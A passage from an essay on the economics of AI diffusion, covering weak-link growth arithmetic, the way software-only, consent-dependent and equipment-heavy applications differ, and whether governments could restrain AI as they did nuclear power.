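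We can reproduce that result by assuming that output requires writing and construction in fixed proportions. Suppose each unit takes half a day of each, and workers can do either. After AI makes writing 100 times faster, a unit takes 0.005 + 0.5 = 0.505 days, so the same people produce 1.98 times as much. They now spend 99 percent of their time on construction, and further improvements in writing make almost no difference. Output would grow more if customers bought more writing in place of construction as AI made writing cheaper.

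The economists Aghion, Jones and Jones extend the idea to research. They write that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". For example, if AI reads the scientific literature instantly but people still have to move liquids between test tubes, laboratory work limits the number of discoveries. The economist Matt Clancy concludes that automating only some steps in research would not make growth accelerate continuously.

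Much of what The Gradient's essay says about AI's technical limits is now out of date, but the weak-link arithmetic does not depend on those claims. The possible gain in output depends on how much work AI eventually does. If AI does a share s of all work in almost no time, output can rise by a factor of up to 1/(1 − s), which is 2 if AI does half the work, 10 if it does 90 percent and 100 if it does 99 percent.

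This is why people who agree about the theory can make different forecasts. Patel expects AI to become better than people at everything, which would leave hardly any human weak links. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to move to tasks that AI cannot yet do, including new ones, which would keep human work important. Neither side can prove its case from the model, because s is an input to it.

### Three kinds of AI application

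AI applications differ in what they need besides the software, so the earlier cases do not all apply to all of them.

| Kind of application | Examples | What mainly limits its speed | Closest earlier cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software only | Programming, translation, mathematics | Checking the output and reorganizing work | Corn syrup in soft drinks |
| Needs consent | Prescribing medicine, giving legal advice | Evidence, liability and politics | Human insulin, nuclear merchant ships |
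| Needs heavy equipment | Humanoid robots, new factories | Manufacturing, finance and the life of old equipment | Electric cars, reactors, stalk ethanol |

Software-only applications should spread fastest because a firm can try AI on one task and go back if the results disappoint, as Coca-Cola could with corn syrup. But AI's work is harder to check. A chemist could test a tankload of syrup with a few samples, but AI's mistakes vary from one answer to the next, so somebody may have to check every answer, which adds to the price. AI should spread sooner where a computer can do the checking, as with mathematical proofs and much programming. Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between AI's performance on these tasks and on open-ended ones.

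Regulators can approve a technology quickly if they know what they are approving, as they did with human insulin. AI is harder to assess because regulators cannot check in advance every situation in which it will be used. Professions and trade unions may also resist it. Kapoor and colleagues mention bans on legal advice from AI. Williams notes that London Underground drivers earn almost twice the national median, although the technology to replace at least part of their work has existed for decades.

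Still, most AI services are in a better position than a nuclear ship, which needed permission from every port on its route. A driverless taxi company can make money in Phoenix while New York refuses it permission, then use its Phoenix safety record to persuade New York.

Robots and factories take time to build even after the technology works well and has permission to operate. Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* estimates that it would take 10 to 20 years to go from the first robot with all the necessary human abilities to between 100 million and a billion affordable ones. Electric car sales, which grew by about 45 percent a year between 2020 and 2025, provide a rough check. If companies made 100,000 such robots in the first year and production then grew at that rate, the total would pass 100 million in year 17 and a billion in year 23. If production doubled every year, it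 would pass those totals in years 10 and 14. These figures ignore robots that wear out.

Robots could spread as electric cars have, because factories can make them in large numbers and buyers can start with one. They could also stall like the plants that made ethanol from stalks, which worked in trials but not in daily use. Using AI to design reactors or chemical plants would do little to change how quickly they spread, because owners would still have to pay for each plant before selling anything.

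Many important applications need more than one of these things. AI might design a molecule for a new medicine within days, but the medicine would then need years of trials, and perhaps a new factory, before most patients could take it.

### Could governments restrain AI as they restrained nuclear power?

In AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, Jeffrey Heninger argues that enforcing a long pause in AI development would not take a worldwide police state, contrary to what some opponents of a pause claim. He points out that American regulators made new nuclear reactors uneconomic with ordinary rules. No reactor begun in the United States after 1978 was finished until 2023, yet the rest of the economy kept growing.

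Heninger gives other examples. Opposition from scientists and activists has prevented even research on geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. Regulators rarely allow researchers to infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Chinese authorities arrested a scientist who had altered the genes of human embryos. Treaties sometimes fail, as when the Soviet Union signed one against biological weapons but secretly kept developing them. Most of the pauses that Heninger describes have lasted about 50 years, so they are weak evidence of whether a government could stop a technology for good.

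The main objection is that AI offers its users far more than these technologies did, and much sooner. A company that orders a reactor may wait ten years for its first revenue. Suppose an employer pays $20 a month for an AI subscription for a worker whose time costs $40 an hour. If AI saves the worker 50 minutes a week, the average that American workers reported, the employer saves $33 a week and recovers the monthly fee within days. Workers may overestimate the time they save, but even a tenth of that saving would cover most of the cost.

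Fast repayment also gives users a reason to oppose a ban. Heninger cites elsewhere an estimate that closing the first half of Germany's reactors cost each German about $19 a year. Few people would notice that on a bill, and nobody can identify who died from the extra air pollution. If the government banned AI, the worker in the example would lose about $1,700 worth of time a year and would know that the government was responsible.

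Heninger replies that politicians cannot distinguish promises about AI from the hype that surrounds other technologies. This reply is weaker than it was in 2023, because more than a billion people now use chatbots, but it still has some force for AI that nobody has built yet. Heninger also notes that only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, and that the computing power needed to train leading models is expensive and easy to track. Both facts make AI easier to regulate, much as large, visible plants did for nuclear power.

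The American nuclear case is a weaker precedent than it looks, because utilities cancelled reactors due to lack of demand as well as regulation. Europe's quotas on corn syrup are more relevant to AI applications. They held back a profitable product for decades to protect beet farmers, and lawyers or doctors might win similar protection from AI, especially for services that customers have never been able to buy and so do not miss.

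Quotas on AI would be harder to enforce. Customs officers can stop a tanker of syrup at the border, but a user can reach a foreign AI service online or download a model and run it at home. Heninger accepts that preventing an invention is much easier than preventing its spread. A government that wanted to restrain AI as a whole would have to control the training of new models, because it could not recall the copies people already have.
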